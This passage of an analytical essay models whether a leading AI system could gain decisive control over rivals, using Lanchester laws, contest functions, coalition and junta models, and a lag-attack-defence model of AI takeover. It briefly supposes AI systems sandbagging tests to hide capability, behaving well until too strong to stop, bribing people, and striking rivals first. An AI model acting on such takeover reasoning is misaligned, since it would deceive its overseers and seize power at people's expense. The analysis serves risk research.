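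The square law applies when everyone can aim at everyone. Suppose side A has A fighters, each of whom knocks out α enemies per minute, and side B has B fighters who each knock out β per minute. A then loses β × B fighters per minute and B loses α × A. It follows that the quantity

α × A² − β × B²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, A wins, and if it is negative, B wins. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If ten fighters meet six of the same quality, four of the ten survive under the linear law and eight under the square law.

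The two laws give very different answers for a single superior system that faces many rivals.

| Forces | Quality needed under the linear law | Quality needed under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| One against nine | More than 9 times | More than 81 times |
| Three against nine | More than 3 times | More than 9 times |
| Nine against nine | More than 1 time | More than 1 time |

"Quality" here includes both attack and defence. A system that knocks out rivals nine times as fast and is nine times as hard to knock out has 81 times the quality, so the square law is less demanding than it looks. The 81-fold requirement also assumes that the nine rivals fight at the same time. If the single system can fight them one after another, it needs only 9 times the quality of each to beat them all, even under the square law. It loses a little strength in each fight, but only one rival attacks it at a time.

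Both laws leave out luck. Hirshleifer points out that in Lanchester's equations the stronger side is certain to win, however narrow its advantage, which corresponds to an infinitely large m in Tullock's formula. Lanchester's laws are therefore better for working out how to measure strength than for predicting who wins. We could use them to calculate each side's strength, then put the results into a contest function and let m account for luck.

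### What copying changes

Unlike an army, which can't copy its best soldier, an AI company with spare machines can copy its best model. Under the square law, a leader with one copy must be more than 81 times as good as each of nine rivals to beat them together. With three copies it must be more than 9 times as good, and with nine copies only slightly better. So a leader can make up for a smaller lead in quality by running more machines. Its followers can do the same, and a follower with three times as many copies as the leader cancels out a ninefold lead in quality.

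The square law also affects which models are worth running. Suppose a large model needs twice as much computing power per copy as a small one, so the same machines can run only half as many copies. For the large model to be the better choice, each copy must be more than twice as good as a copy of the small one under the linear law, and more than four times as good under the square law. If AI conflict followed the square law, a lead in computing power would matter more than an equal lead in model quality, and stealing a rival's machines could be more useful than stealing its model.

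However, it is doubtful that AI conflict would follow the square law. Lanchester's model treats losses as permanent, but anyone who still has an AI model's files can restart a deleted copy on any suitable machine. A side would instead run out of machines, electricity or network access. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that disables one copy may disable all of them, and nine copies would then be no safer than one. Nine rivals with different models and software would be harder to disable at once. A side's strength could therefore grow with the square of its numbers, in proportion to them, or hardly at all, depending on how the fight takes place and how much the copies have in common.

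### Whether strength is one number

Tullock's and Elo's formulas both assume that a single number describes how strong each side is. This assumption is easy to check because it implies that if A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 3 to 1, then A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1.

The formula fails most severely when results are circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three get the same Elo rating, and the formula predicts even odds for every match even though each result is certain. Something similar could happen with AI systems that have different specialities. One system might be best at hacking, a second might run on isolated machines that no hacker can reach, and a third might be good at persuading the people who guard those machines. There would then be no leader in the sense that the formulas require, and a system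 with a large lead in general capability could still be almost certain to lose to one particular rival. The formulas work best between systems that have similar profiles and differ mainly in level.

### Whether contests repeat

Decisiveness also depends on whether the contest is a battle or a war. Suppose a war is a tug-of-war that a side wins once it is eight battles ahead. The odds of winning the war are then the odds of winning a battle raised to the eighth power. A side that is twice as strong, with m at 0.5, wins 59 percent of the battles but 94 percent of the wars. The same formula applies to the war as to the battle, with m at 4 instead of 0.5. Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, also models war as a tug-of-war, treating each battle as an auction in which both sides pay for their efforts, win or lose. He offers this model as a reason for using Tullock's function for wars.

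A long conflict can strongly favour the more capable side even if luck dominates each encounter. If two AI systems probed each other's defences thousands of times a day and the gains accumulated, a modest advantage could become overwhelming fairly quickly.

Repetition can also work against the leader. A unipolar outcome requires lasting control, so if rivals recover after each defeat and try again, the leader has to win every time. A leader with a 94 percent chance in each of ten separate challenges has about a 55 percent chance of surviving them all. At m = 4, the leader must be 3.1 times as strong as its challenger to have a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten, compared with 1.7 times for a single contest. It therefore matters whether the first victory is large enough to prevent a second challenge.

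### Whether anyone can estimate decisiveness for AI

Estimating m requires data from many contests in which both sides' strengths and the result are known. No such data exist for wars between advanced AI systems, since none has happened. Dupuy's curves come from armies with similar weapons and organisation, and there is little reason to think that an m estimated from them would apply to AI systems attacking each other's networks.

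To help estimate m, researchers could have AI systems attack and defend computer networks in staged contests, vary the computing power on each side and do the same calculation as in the chess example. But staged contests have rules and boundaries, while in a real conflict a system might bribe an employee, cut off its rival's electricity or persuade a government to step in. An estimate that leaves out such moves could be too low if they let the stronger side finish off its rival, or too high if they give the weaker side ways to escape.

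The estimate also depends on the measure of strength. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, GPT-5 has about 16 times the task time horizon of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we took that ratio as R and set m to 1, GPT-5 would win a conflict between them 94 percent of the time. With m at 0.25, it would win 67 percent. Both values of m are guesses, and the time horizons give no reason to prefer either. Anyone who claims that a twofold or tenfold lead would be decisive is also assuming a value for m, usually without saying so.

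## Whether the weaker would unite

In a group of ten AI systems, a leader with 40 percent of the total strength is weaker than the other nine combined, but this helps the nine only if they fight on the same side. Political scientists call resistance to a rising power "balancing". *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, distinguishes internal balancing, when a state expands its own capabilities, from external balancing, when several states form a coalition.

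In the 1480s, Naples, Milan and Florence were allied against Venice. The historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that Venice was stronger than any one of them but much weaker than all three together, and their league kept it in check. The league fell apart in the early 1490s, when Milan quarrelled with Naples and encouraged the king of France to invade.

### The argument for a coalition

Followers can stop a leader in this way only if four things are true. They must notice that the leader is pulling ahead. They must expect it to dominate them, and mind enough to resist even at a loss to themselves. They must be able to combine their strength, and they must do so before the leader is stronger than all of them together.

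People who play strategy games such as Civilization know this argument from experience. An early lead tends to grow, because more land brings more cities, which bring more research and more soldiers, which bring more land. Against computer opponents, which don't foresee this, a good player becomes unbeatable. But when people play each other, they gang up on whoever is ahead. After several rounds of diplomacy, they have often formed two large alliances of almost equal strength, fighting a war that neither can win.

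Advanced AI systems should understand the danger at least as well as people do. A system with a small lead might beat any single rival but lose to several at once. If so, we should expect a handful of systems to hold each other in check for a long time, unless one grows too fast for the others to organise.

The analogy makes coalitions look easier to form than they are. Players can talk to each other instantly, can usually see the score, and mostly care about little except winning, whereas kings had slow messengers, poor information about each other's armies, and many other concerns. AI systems would be able to talk as fast as players, but their knowledge of each other may be closer to that of kings.

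### The historical record

Kenneth Waltz, whose work popularised classifying international systems by poles, thought balancing was close to a law. He wrote that hegemony, the dominance of one state over others, leads to balance, and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe.

A group of nine scholars examined other cases in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, China before its unification, the rise of Rome (two studies), the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the outcome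 "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

This is good evidence against the idea that weaker states reliably unite in time. We can't infer from it how often they fail, because the cases leave out modern Europe, where most scholars think a rough balance held. Hegemony in these studies is also a weaker condition than a unipolar outcome in the AI debate. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Even the Roman Empire, their archetype, had the Parthians and German tribes on its borders.

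*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post by a scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject, similarly concludes that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory. A weak version might survive if it separates what states do to balance from the prediction that a balance results. That version would allow for states trying to stop a leader and failing.

Europe's balance may have depended on newcomers as well as on alliances among its original members. Kaufman and colleagues discuss one explanation in which new powers from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, entered whenever a state at the centre became too strong. If AI is similar, a balance could depend on companies or governments that nobody yet counts as rivals. But a newcomer can help only if it enters with enough computing power to affect the balance.

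### Why followers stay out

The best-known obstacle to a coalition is free riding. If a coalition stops the leader, every follower benefits, including those that did nothing. Consider a leader six times as strong as each of nine followers, whose strengths add up, in a contest with a decisiveness of 4. Together, all nine followers have an 84 percent chance of winning, and eight have a 76 percent chance. The ninth follower's help adds less than 8 percentage points. If fighting does a follower harm equal to a tenth of what it stands to lose, the ninth is better off staying out.

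The other eight have reason to fight, since each adds about 11 points, but only if they expect the rest to fight too. A follower that expects fewer than three others to join does better by staying out, so it is also possible that none of them fights. If a follower must give up a fifth of what is at stake to fight, it has no selfish reason to join, because no follower can add more than 17.5 points, even though all nine would be far better off if they all fought.

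A follower can also join the leader in return for better treatment, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Each defection weakens the coalition and strengthens the leader. With the same numbers, one defection reduces the coalition's chance of winning from 84 to 63 percent, and a second reduces it to 37 percent. A leader with 40 percent of the total strength therefore becomes the favourite once two of its nine rivals join it.

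Ambitious states have long known how to divide their opponents. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. The political scientist Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on ancient China for Kaufman and colleagues, stresses that a rising power can reward some potential opponents for staying out or switching sides, and can bribe officials inside the states it wants to conquer. An AI leader could offer computing power, access to its best model, or a promise of safety. It could make the offer to a rival company's managers, to its government, or perhaps to the rival AI system itself.

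Followers may also not know whom to unite against. Kaufman and colleagues point out that several great powers may want to dominate at once, so weakening one can help another dominate. A state may even side with a strong but distant power against a slightly weaker neighbour. Similarly, two AI companies in the same country could easily fear each other more than a stronger foreign laboratory. A government that rushes to contain a leading foreign laboratory might itself build the system that dominates everyone.

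Secrecy makes it harder for weaker rivals to tell whom to unite against. Armies are hard to hide, but a company can use its best model internally for months before outsiders learn how good it is, and a system that expects opposition might deliberately do badly on tests. Existing measures of capability are so rough that rivals could disagree about who is ahead even if nobody were hiding anything.

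Weaker states may also recognize the leader's strength and not fear it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was far stronger than any other state, but the other great powers formed no military alliance against it. The political scientist T. V. Paul proposed that they were balancing in a softer way, by obstructing American foreign policy, according to *Restraining Great Powers* (2020), a review of his book. Critics cited by Kaufman and colleagues replied that this was just ordinary diplomatic friction.

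The lack of an alliance could mean that other states did not expect America to conquer them, or that the gap was already too large for resistance to be worthwhile. If the first explanation also holds for AI, and followers unite only against a leader that frightens them, a leader that behaves well for long enough could become too powerful for them to stop.

Internal balancing also faces obstacles. A state can try to copy whatever makes the leader strong, but such reforms usually hurt powerful people at home, who resist them. A lagging AI company might have to merge with a competitor, share its secrets with an ally or accept government control. Its managers and investors could delay these steps for years, and competition law might forbid some of them.

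AI systems acting for themselves would have fewer of these problems. They could negotiate in seconds, and a system made of identical copies would have no managers whose careers depend on blocking a reform. But AI systems would still have a reason to free ride, and a system strong enough to be useful in a coalition might also be able to betray it.

### Why distrust can protect the weak

Members of a coalition have to consider that once they have removed a common enemy, the strongest among them may remove the others. The economist Gordon Tullock expected a military junta to shrink to a single ruler in this way. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin recount his view in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) and show that the process can stop sooner.

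In their model, a group has no laws or outside authority to protect its members. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any set of members with more than half the group's total can expel the rest. Those who remain divide all the resources in proportion to their power, so each wants the other remaining members to have as little total power as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise, and expulsion is permanent.

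Suppose three members, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Expelling a member takes more than half of the total power of 12, so any two can expel the third, but none can do it alone. If B and C expel A, C holds 5 of the remaining 9, so it then expels B and keeps everything. B can foresee this and refuses to join C. A refuses to join either B or C for the same reason, so no pair forms and all three stay.

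The weakest of the three members survives because the other two don't trust each other. If the leader's power rises from 5 to 8, the leader has more power than the other two combined and rules alone. But a smaller gap is not always safer. If all three have equal power, any two can expel the third and then live together safely, because neither has a majority.

A leader can lose everything even when it is twice as strong as the runner-up. If a member with a power of 10 joins the original three, whose powers are 3, 4 and 5, those three hold 12 of the total 22. That is enough to expel the leader, and they can do so safely because they are stable as a group of three. A stronger runner-up can make the leader safer. If the runner-up has 8 instead of 5, the members with 3 and 4 won't join it against the leader, because it would hold a majority in the group that remained. Instead, the members with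 3, 8 and 10 expel the one with 4.

Among many members of nearly equal power, the only stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the previous size plus one. A group of four is unstable because three members can expel the fourth and form a stable group of three. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. Seven is stable because expelling anyone takes at least four members, and a remaining group of four, five or six would break up again. Ten nearly equal AI systems would therefore shrink to seven by expelling the three strongest, since the survivors prefer to share power with the weakest partners they can still win with.

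The same rules can be applied to ten systems with one leader and nine followers of nearly equal power.

| Leader's power compared with each follower's | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 times | Seven followers |
| 2 to 3 times | The leader and four followers |
| 3 to 5 times | Seven followers |
| 5 to 6 times | The leader and six followers |
| 6 to 8 times | The leader and eight followers |
| 8 to 9 times | All ten |
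| More than 9 times | The leader alone |

In this model, the leader and its nine followers all survive only when the leader is slightly too weak to beat the other nine combined. At 8.5 times each follower's power, the leader needs help to win, but any follower that helped it would be removed next. Removing the leader would take all nine followers, and seven of them would then expel the other two. A slightly stronger leader could beat all nine and would rule alone.

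These results are too fragile to use as forecasts. A small error in measuring power can move a group from one row of the table to another, and the results depend on members reasoning perfectly about what everyone will do several steps ahead. In the model, the stronger side also always wins and suffers no losses, whereas real coalitions are sometimes defeated. Still, AI systems with no authority above them would be in much the same position as the members of a junta. Whether a coalition forms against the leader would depend partly on the gaps among the followers, so the size of the leader's lead would not be enough to predict it.

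### Whether AI systems could bargain better than states

Fighting wastes resources, so rivals usually have something to gain from a deal. Suppose a leader has a 60 percent chance of beating a follower in a war over 100 units of resources, and the war would destroy 20 of them. On average, the leader would get 48 units by fighting and the follower would get 32. Both would do better by splitting the 100 units 60 to 40.

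States often fail to reach such deals because they disagree about who would win, or because nobody can enforce the terms. If both sides expect the leader's chance of winning to rise to 90 percent next year, the leader could then get 72 units on average by fighting, so it would have little reason to settle for 60. The follower might prefer to fight now for 32 units, since next year it could hope for 28 at most. A promise from the leader to keep the original split would remove this reason to fight if the follower could believe it.

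AI systems might be able to make such promises believable by inspecting each other's code, or by jointly building a third system that controls the important computers and weapons and enforces the agreement. They could even replace their separate goals with a shared compromise, so that neither would still want to cheat.

All of this is speculative. Present-day AI models are very hard to interpret, even for their developers. Inspecting one copy does not reveal what other copies are running elsewhere, and either side could keep an unmodified copy hidden on a disk. A more capable system might build a back door into the enforcer that the less capable one couldn't find. If companies or governments still control the systems, a system's promise is worth little unless its owners are bound as well.

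The parties would also have to agree on the terms. Even if they agreed to divide resources according to power, they could disagree about whether power means strength or the chance of winning. If both accepted that one system was twice as strong as the other, the weaker one would get a third of the resources under the first meaning but, if decisiveness is 4, only a seventeenth under the second.

Better bargaining would not necessarily preserve a balance either. The members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stay together because they cannot make binding promises. If they could, 3 and 4 might promise never to betray each other and then expel 5, raising their shares from 25 and 33 percent to 43 and 57 percent. If the shares were negotiable, 5 could respond by offering 3 half of everything, and 4 could try to beat that offer. Until someone made a binding promise, the third member could disrupt any agreement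 between the other two with a better offer. The outcome could then depend on who commits first, and being slightly faster might matter more than being much stronger.

### Whether a lasting deal would be a singleton

If all the AI systems made a binding agreement, they might prevent war permanently. They might also create a singleton, since Bostrom's definition requires a single decision-making agency at the top, which need not be a single ruler.

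Whether a balance of power survives an agreement between the systems depends on how the agreement works. If each system keeps its own forces and honours the deal because the others would punish it for cheating, the balance remains, and any of them could leave with some chance of surviving. But if they hand their forces to a common enforcer that no member can resist, or all adopt the same compromise goal, there is one agency at the top. By Bostrom's definition the outcome is then unipolar, even if the members share the benefits equally. Ten equally capable systems could therefore end a balance of power with no capability gap between them.

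People could be worse off under such a deal than under an uneasy balance. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, even a very weak humanity can have the place in a coalition that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for. If two blocs of AI systems have 49.7 and 49.3 percent of all power and humanity has the remaining 1 percent, neither bloc has a majority. The weaker bloc would not help the stronger one get rid of humanity, because the weaker bloc would be next. Humanity loses this protection if the stronger bloc gains half a percentage point from the weaker one, because the stronger bloc can then rule alone. Humanity also loses it if the two blocs find a way to trust each other, because neither then needs humanity as an ally.

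## The gap as a head start in time

A contest function compares the strength of two sides at one moment. But a follower that cannot defend itself today might be able to next month, so the leader may have to strike before the follower is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race and express the capability gap as a number of days.

### The lag-attack-defence model

The model has two AI systems that both seek power. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the system comes into existence and ends when it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack as fast as it can, and the follower prepares a defence. The attack permanently disables the follower unless the defence is ready in time.

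Let T be the length of a takeoff, A the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack, and D the time it takes to build a defence. L is the lag, meaning how much later the follower's takeoff starts. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after T + A days and the defence is ready after L + T + D days. The leader wins if

T + A < L + T + D.

T appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

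A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, the leader needs a head start of more than 10 days. With a takeoff of 100 days, the leader finishes its attack on day 130, and a follower that started 10 days later finishes its defence on the same day. With a takeoff of 1,000 days, both finish on day 1,030. A slower takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally, so it gives the follower no extra protection.

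This works only if both takeoffs last equally long. If the follower's lasts 5 percent longer, perhaps because its makers put more effort into aligning it, the lag grows by 5 days in the first case and 50 days in the second.

The critical lag is A − D, so it rises if attack and defence slow in the same proportion and falls if they speed up in the same proportion. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources makes both tasks take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the follower's defence is ready after 126. If faster systems could do both tasks in a tenth of the original time, the critical lag would fall from 50 days to 5.

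If a defence takes longer than an attack, any lead is enough to end a balance of power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards this view because, in computer security, a defender is unlikely to find the same flaw as the attacker when both have few resources. They add that the advantage may pass to the defender as both sides spend more.

### When the times are uncertain

Nobody knows these times for advanced AI, but we can describe each one with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Say that the attack takes 30 days on average, the defence 20 and the lag is 15, with standard deviations of 10, 10 and 5 days. The leader's margin, L + D − A, then averages 5 days. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is

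√(5² + 10² + 10²) = 15 days.

The average margin is a third of a standard deviation above zero, which gives the leader about a 63 percent chance of winning. Its chance would be 50 percent with an average lag of 10 days, 90 percent with 29 days and 99 percent with 45 days, so the critical lag is no longer a sharp threshold.

Attack and defence times probably vary together. A lack of internet access, for example, would lengthen both. If both always differed from their averages by the same number of days, only the lag would affect the margin. With an average lag of 15 days, the leader's chance would then rise from 63 to 84 percent.

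Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also describe a rougher method that needs no distributions. The leader is certain to win if the defence takes longer than the attack, or if the lag alone is longer than the attack. In their example, someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might be 92 percent sure that at least one of these conditions holds. That person should then put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92 percent or more. The chance can be higher because the leader can also win when neither condition holds. If the attack takes 30 days and the other two times are 20 and 15 days, the leader wins by 5 days, because the lag and the defence add up to 35.

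### Whether the leader would attack

So far the leader attacks automatically. In a second version of the model, it attacks only if it expects to gain by doing so. Let V be the value it places on winning, N the value of leaving the follower alone and F the value of a failed attack. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N,

which means that p must be above (N − F) / (V − F). With the bell curves above, we can turn this chance into the average lag that the leader needs before it attacks. The values in the table are invented, and winning is always worth 100.

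| Value of leaving the follower alone | Value of a failed attack | Chance of winning needed | Average lag needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Any | Any |
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 10 days |
| 50 | −50 | 67% | 16 days |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 29 days |

In the first row, a failed attack carries no penalty, so the leader may as well try. The leader is more cautious if failure would bring a penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade with the follower, or if it is content with what it already has, as in the last row. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AI systems that care much less about the distant future, since they would gain less from getting rid of their rivals. They think it may be easier to change what the systems value and believe than to change how long attacks and defences take.

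The follower's choice is simpler. If the leader attacks, a follower without a defence loses everything, so it does no worse by trying to defend itself and failing. It should therefore defend even if it will probably be too late. Unless a failed attack would badly hurt the leader, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that leaders will almost always attack and followers will almost always defend.

### When the follower can attack too

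A follower might also try to strike first. Its attack gets through if the attack time plus the follower's lag is shorter than the time the leader needs to build a defence (A + L < D). This can never happen if an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. But if an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 30, a follower five days behind can attack 25 days after the leader's takeoff ends, five days before the leader's defence is ready. A leader that only defended itself would lose, so it has to attack first even if it has no wish to rule.

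Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless conclude that this option changes little, because a follower that attacks has no defence and the leader will probably strike first. They also think the leader would rather attack than defend, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. That is hard to reconcile with a heavy penalty for failure, such as retaliation, which would give a leader with a short lead good reason to defend instead.

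### Doubt about who leads

A system may not know whether it is the leader. It might be sure that the gap is six months but think there is only a 50% chance that it is ahead. Its attack is then less likely to succeed, and an attack on it is more likely, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect this uncertainty to favour defence. They suggest limiting what AI systems can learn about each other's capabilities. But this secrecy would make it harder for followers to know which system to unite against.

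Uncertainty favours defence only if a system that turns out to be behind can still finish its defence in time. A system that is 5 days behind finishes on day 25, before the attack on day 30, but one that is 15 days behind finishes on day 35, which is too late. If a system knew that the lag was 15 days but not who was ahead, it could win only if it attacked and was in fact ahead. If it was behind and the other system attacked, it would lose whatever it had chosen to do. Unless a failed attack would have very bad consequences for it, this uncertainty would push it towards attack.

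Having more followers also favours defence. To end the balance, the leader has to beat each follower before that follower's defence is ready. If it has a 63 percent chance of beating each of nine followers, and these chances are independent, it has only a 1.6 percent chance of beating all nine. Its attacks may also take longer, because it has to divide its resources. If it had to prepare nine different attacks one after another, at 30 days each, and then launch them together, it would need 270 days, and the critical lag would rise from 10 days to 250.

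If all nine followers share a weakness that a single attack can exploit, a lag of 11 days is still enough to end the balance of power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think it is safer for the systems to differ, though they admit that one method may then not align them all.

### If neither victory nor defence is final

In the model, a successful attack disables its victim permanently, and a completed defence works permanently. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say they had computer security in mind, but attacks and defences there are rarely permanent. Companies restore their files from backups after an attack, and attackers look for a new flaw after the old one is fixed.

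The model overestimates what a lead can do if victims can recover. An attack that sets the follower back by 60 days turns a lag of 15 days into one of 75, which makes the next attack easier, but the follower still exists. If defences don't last, the follower is less safe than the model implies. A leader with a 10 percent chance of success each time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The true critical lag could therefore be longer or shorter than A − D, depending on which of the two assumptions is less accurate.

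The model also leaves out how capable the two systems are. In the model, a follower that finishes its defence an hour early survives, even if its attacker is a thousand times as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a contest function could fix this, with each side's strength depending on how long ago its takeoff began. If strength doubles every 30 days, a lag of 15 days makes the leader 1.4 times as strong as the follower, and with a decisiveness of 4 the leader wins 80 percent of the time. If strength doubles only every 120 days, the same lag makes the leader 1.09 times as strong, and it wins 59 percent of the time. They acknowledge that the course of the takeoff would then matter after all.

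### How far behind do rivals usually follow?

Bostrom thinks the effect of a head start depends heavily on the shape of the takeoff. He imagines a project that takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The rival, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15, three months after the leader has reached superintelligence. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

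A lead of six months would not be unusual. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's book, the runner-up in several historical technology races was typically a few months to a few years behind. Nearly every leader in such a race would have had a long enough lead if the critical lag were 10 days, but none would if it were 10 years.

Leads in AI could be shorter if more projects compete. For example, if projects cross the same threshold at random dates within a three-year period, the second follows the first by an average of 12 months when there are two projects, about three months when there are ten, and 11 days when there are a hundred. Openness could also shorten leads. According to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, publishing source code and scientific results could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. Leads could be longer if progress comes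 in unpredictable jumps, because the second project may have to wait a long time for its own jump.

Bostrom also argues that a rival who watches the leader closely may still need months to change its approach. A member of Grace's reading group objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was worse, and that the code might not suit its computers. Such a delay protects a short lead even against a competent spy.

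### Thirty years of progress in three

These historical lags show how long leads tend to be, but not how long a lead must be for its holder to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate that length from history. He was responding to the view that AI progress will be gradual and spread over many projects, so no one can dominate. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster.

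Kokotajlo starts by imagining wars between countries from different periods. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which means a 91 percent chance of winning. He points out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He believes that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should therefore be enough, and if it becomes 100 times faster, about four months should be.

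Kokotajlo argued that a project could get such a lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use what others publish. The project with the most secret discoveries can use those too, so it progresses slightly faster than the others. Secrets would still leak at roughly today's rate, because people would be no faster than before. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States. The project also wouldn't have to sell its technology to survive, because investors already tolerate years of losses.

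Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more. In one scenario, a lead of a year shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as before, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and more than half of that range is below his threshold of 30 years. The scenario works only if progress is at least 60 times as fast or the threshold is lower.

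The comparison with 1939 is also shaky, as Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, partly admits. He imagines a whole country sent back in time with its army and factories, but an AI company with equally advanced technology would have neither. Christiano later agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery".

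### Why the lead shrinks as well

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time.

Faster progress shortens the lead in time that a leader needs, but it also shortens the lead the leader already has by the same factor. Suppose a follower gains 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that the follower lacks, which puts the leader three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas. That equals 30 years of progress at the old speed, which by Kokotajlo's reckoning is the lead it would have needed for world domination before progress sped up.

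He compares two projects that rely entirely on their own ideas to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as though most of the acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

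The same thing happens in the lag-attack-defence model. If attack and defence become ten times faster, the critical lag falls from 10 days to 1. But if the follower's research also becomes ten times faster, a lag of 15 days falls to a day and a half, which is still one and a half times the critical lag, so the leader still wins. The correction also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War, which counts each year of lead as ten years of military progress, because a two-year lead today may no longer be two years long once progress is ten times faster.

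Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a fast-moving world, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. But he no longer thinks that a project would probably keep such a lead while everyone else speeds up, unless it produces a large part of the progress itself. If a single company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough.

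A reader suggested another exception. Spying and leaks depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. If so, secrets would be easier to keep for as long as they matter. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He said only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than during earlier accelerations.

### Time to use a lead

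*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that even a large enough gap has to last long enough for the leader to turn it into control. A system that can break into a rival's network still needs time to take it over completely, and the rival may find a way to resist before then. The leader also cannot disable rivals that it doesn't know about.

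Wu's main example is nuclear weapons. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb test came more than six years later, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Wu adds that rivals only need the means to stop someone else from dominating, which usually takes less time than acquiring the means to dominate. The Soviet Union, for example, only needed enough bombs to deter an attack.

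This is compatible with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's suspicion that attacks are faster than defences. Breaking into a network may well be quicker than securing it, but taking over the world probably takes longer than building something that would deter the attempt.

In the lag-attack-defence model, A therefore has to include all the time until the leader has complete control. Suppose breaking into the follower's network takes 30 days and gaining full control of it takes another 10. A follower that is 15 days behind and needs 20 days for its defence is ready on day 35, before the leader has full control. Including the extra 10 days in A raises the critical lag from 10 days to 20. If the leader also had to take over factories and armies, and needed a year in total, the critical lag would be 345 days.

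## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

A head start produces a larger gap in strength when both sides are improving faster. If both double in strength every week, a 15-day head start makes the leader more than four times as strong as the other side.

### From months to multiples

Suppose both sides double their capability every T months and the follower is always L months behind. Capability here has to be something with a true zero, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day. If the leader's capability after t months is C × 2^(t/T), the follower's is C × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

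ratio = 2^(L/T).

A leader three months ahead is twice as capable if the doubling time T is three months, 8 times as capable if T is one month, and 64 times as capable if T is half a month.

The number of followers matters little when capability doubles steadily. The leader needs a lead of about 3.2 doublings to outweigh nine equal followers whose strengths add up, and about ten doublings to outweigh 999. If capability doubles every month, those leads are just over three months and about ten months.

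Growth may also be slower or faster than steady doubling. If capability rises by the same amount each month, the ratio between the two sides falls towards 1. If growth is hyperbolic, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability approaches infinity at a fixed date. For a simple hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in month E, a lead of L months gives a ratio of 1 + L/(E − t) in month t, which rises without limit as t approaches E. The table shows what happens to a lead of three months in each case.

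| Month | Same amount added each month | Doubling every three months | Hyperbolic growth ending in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
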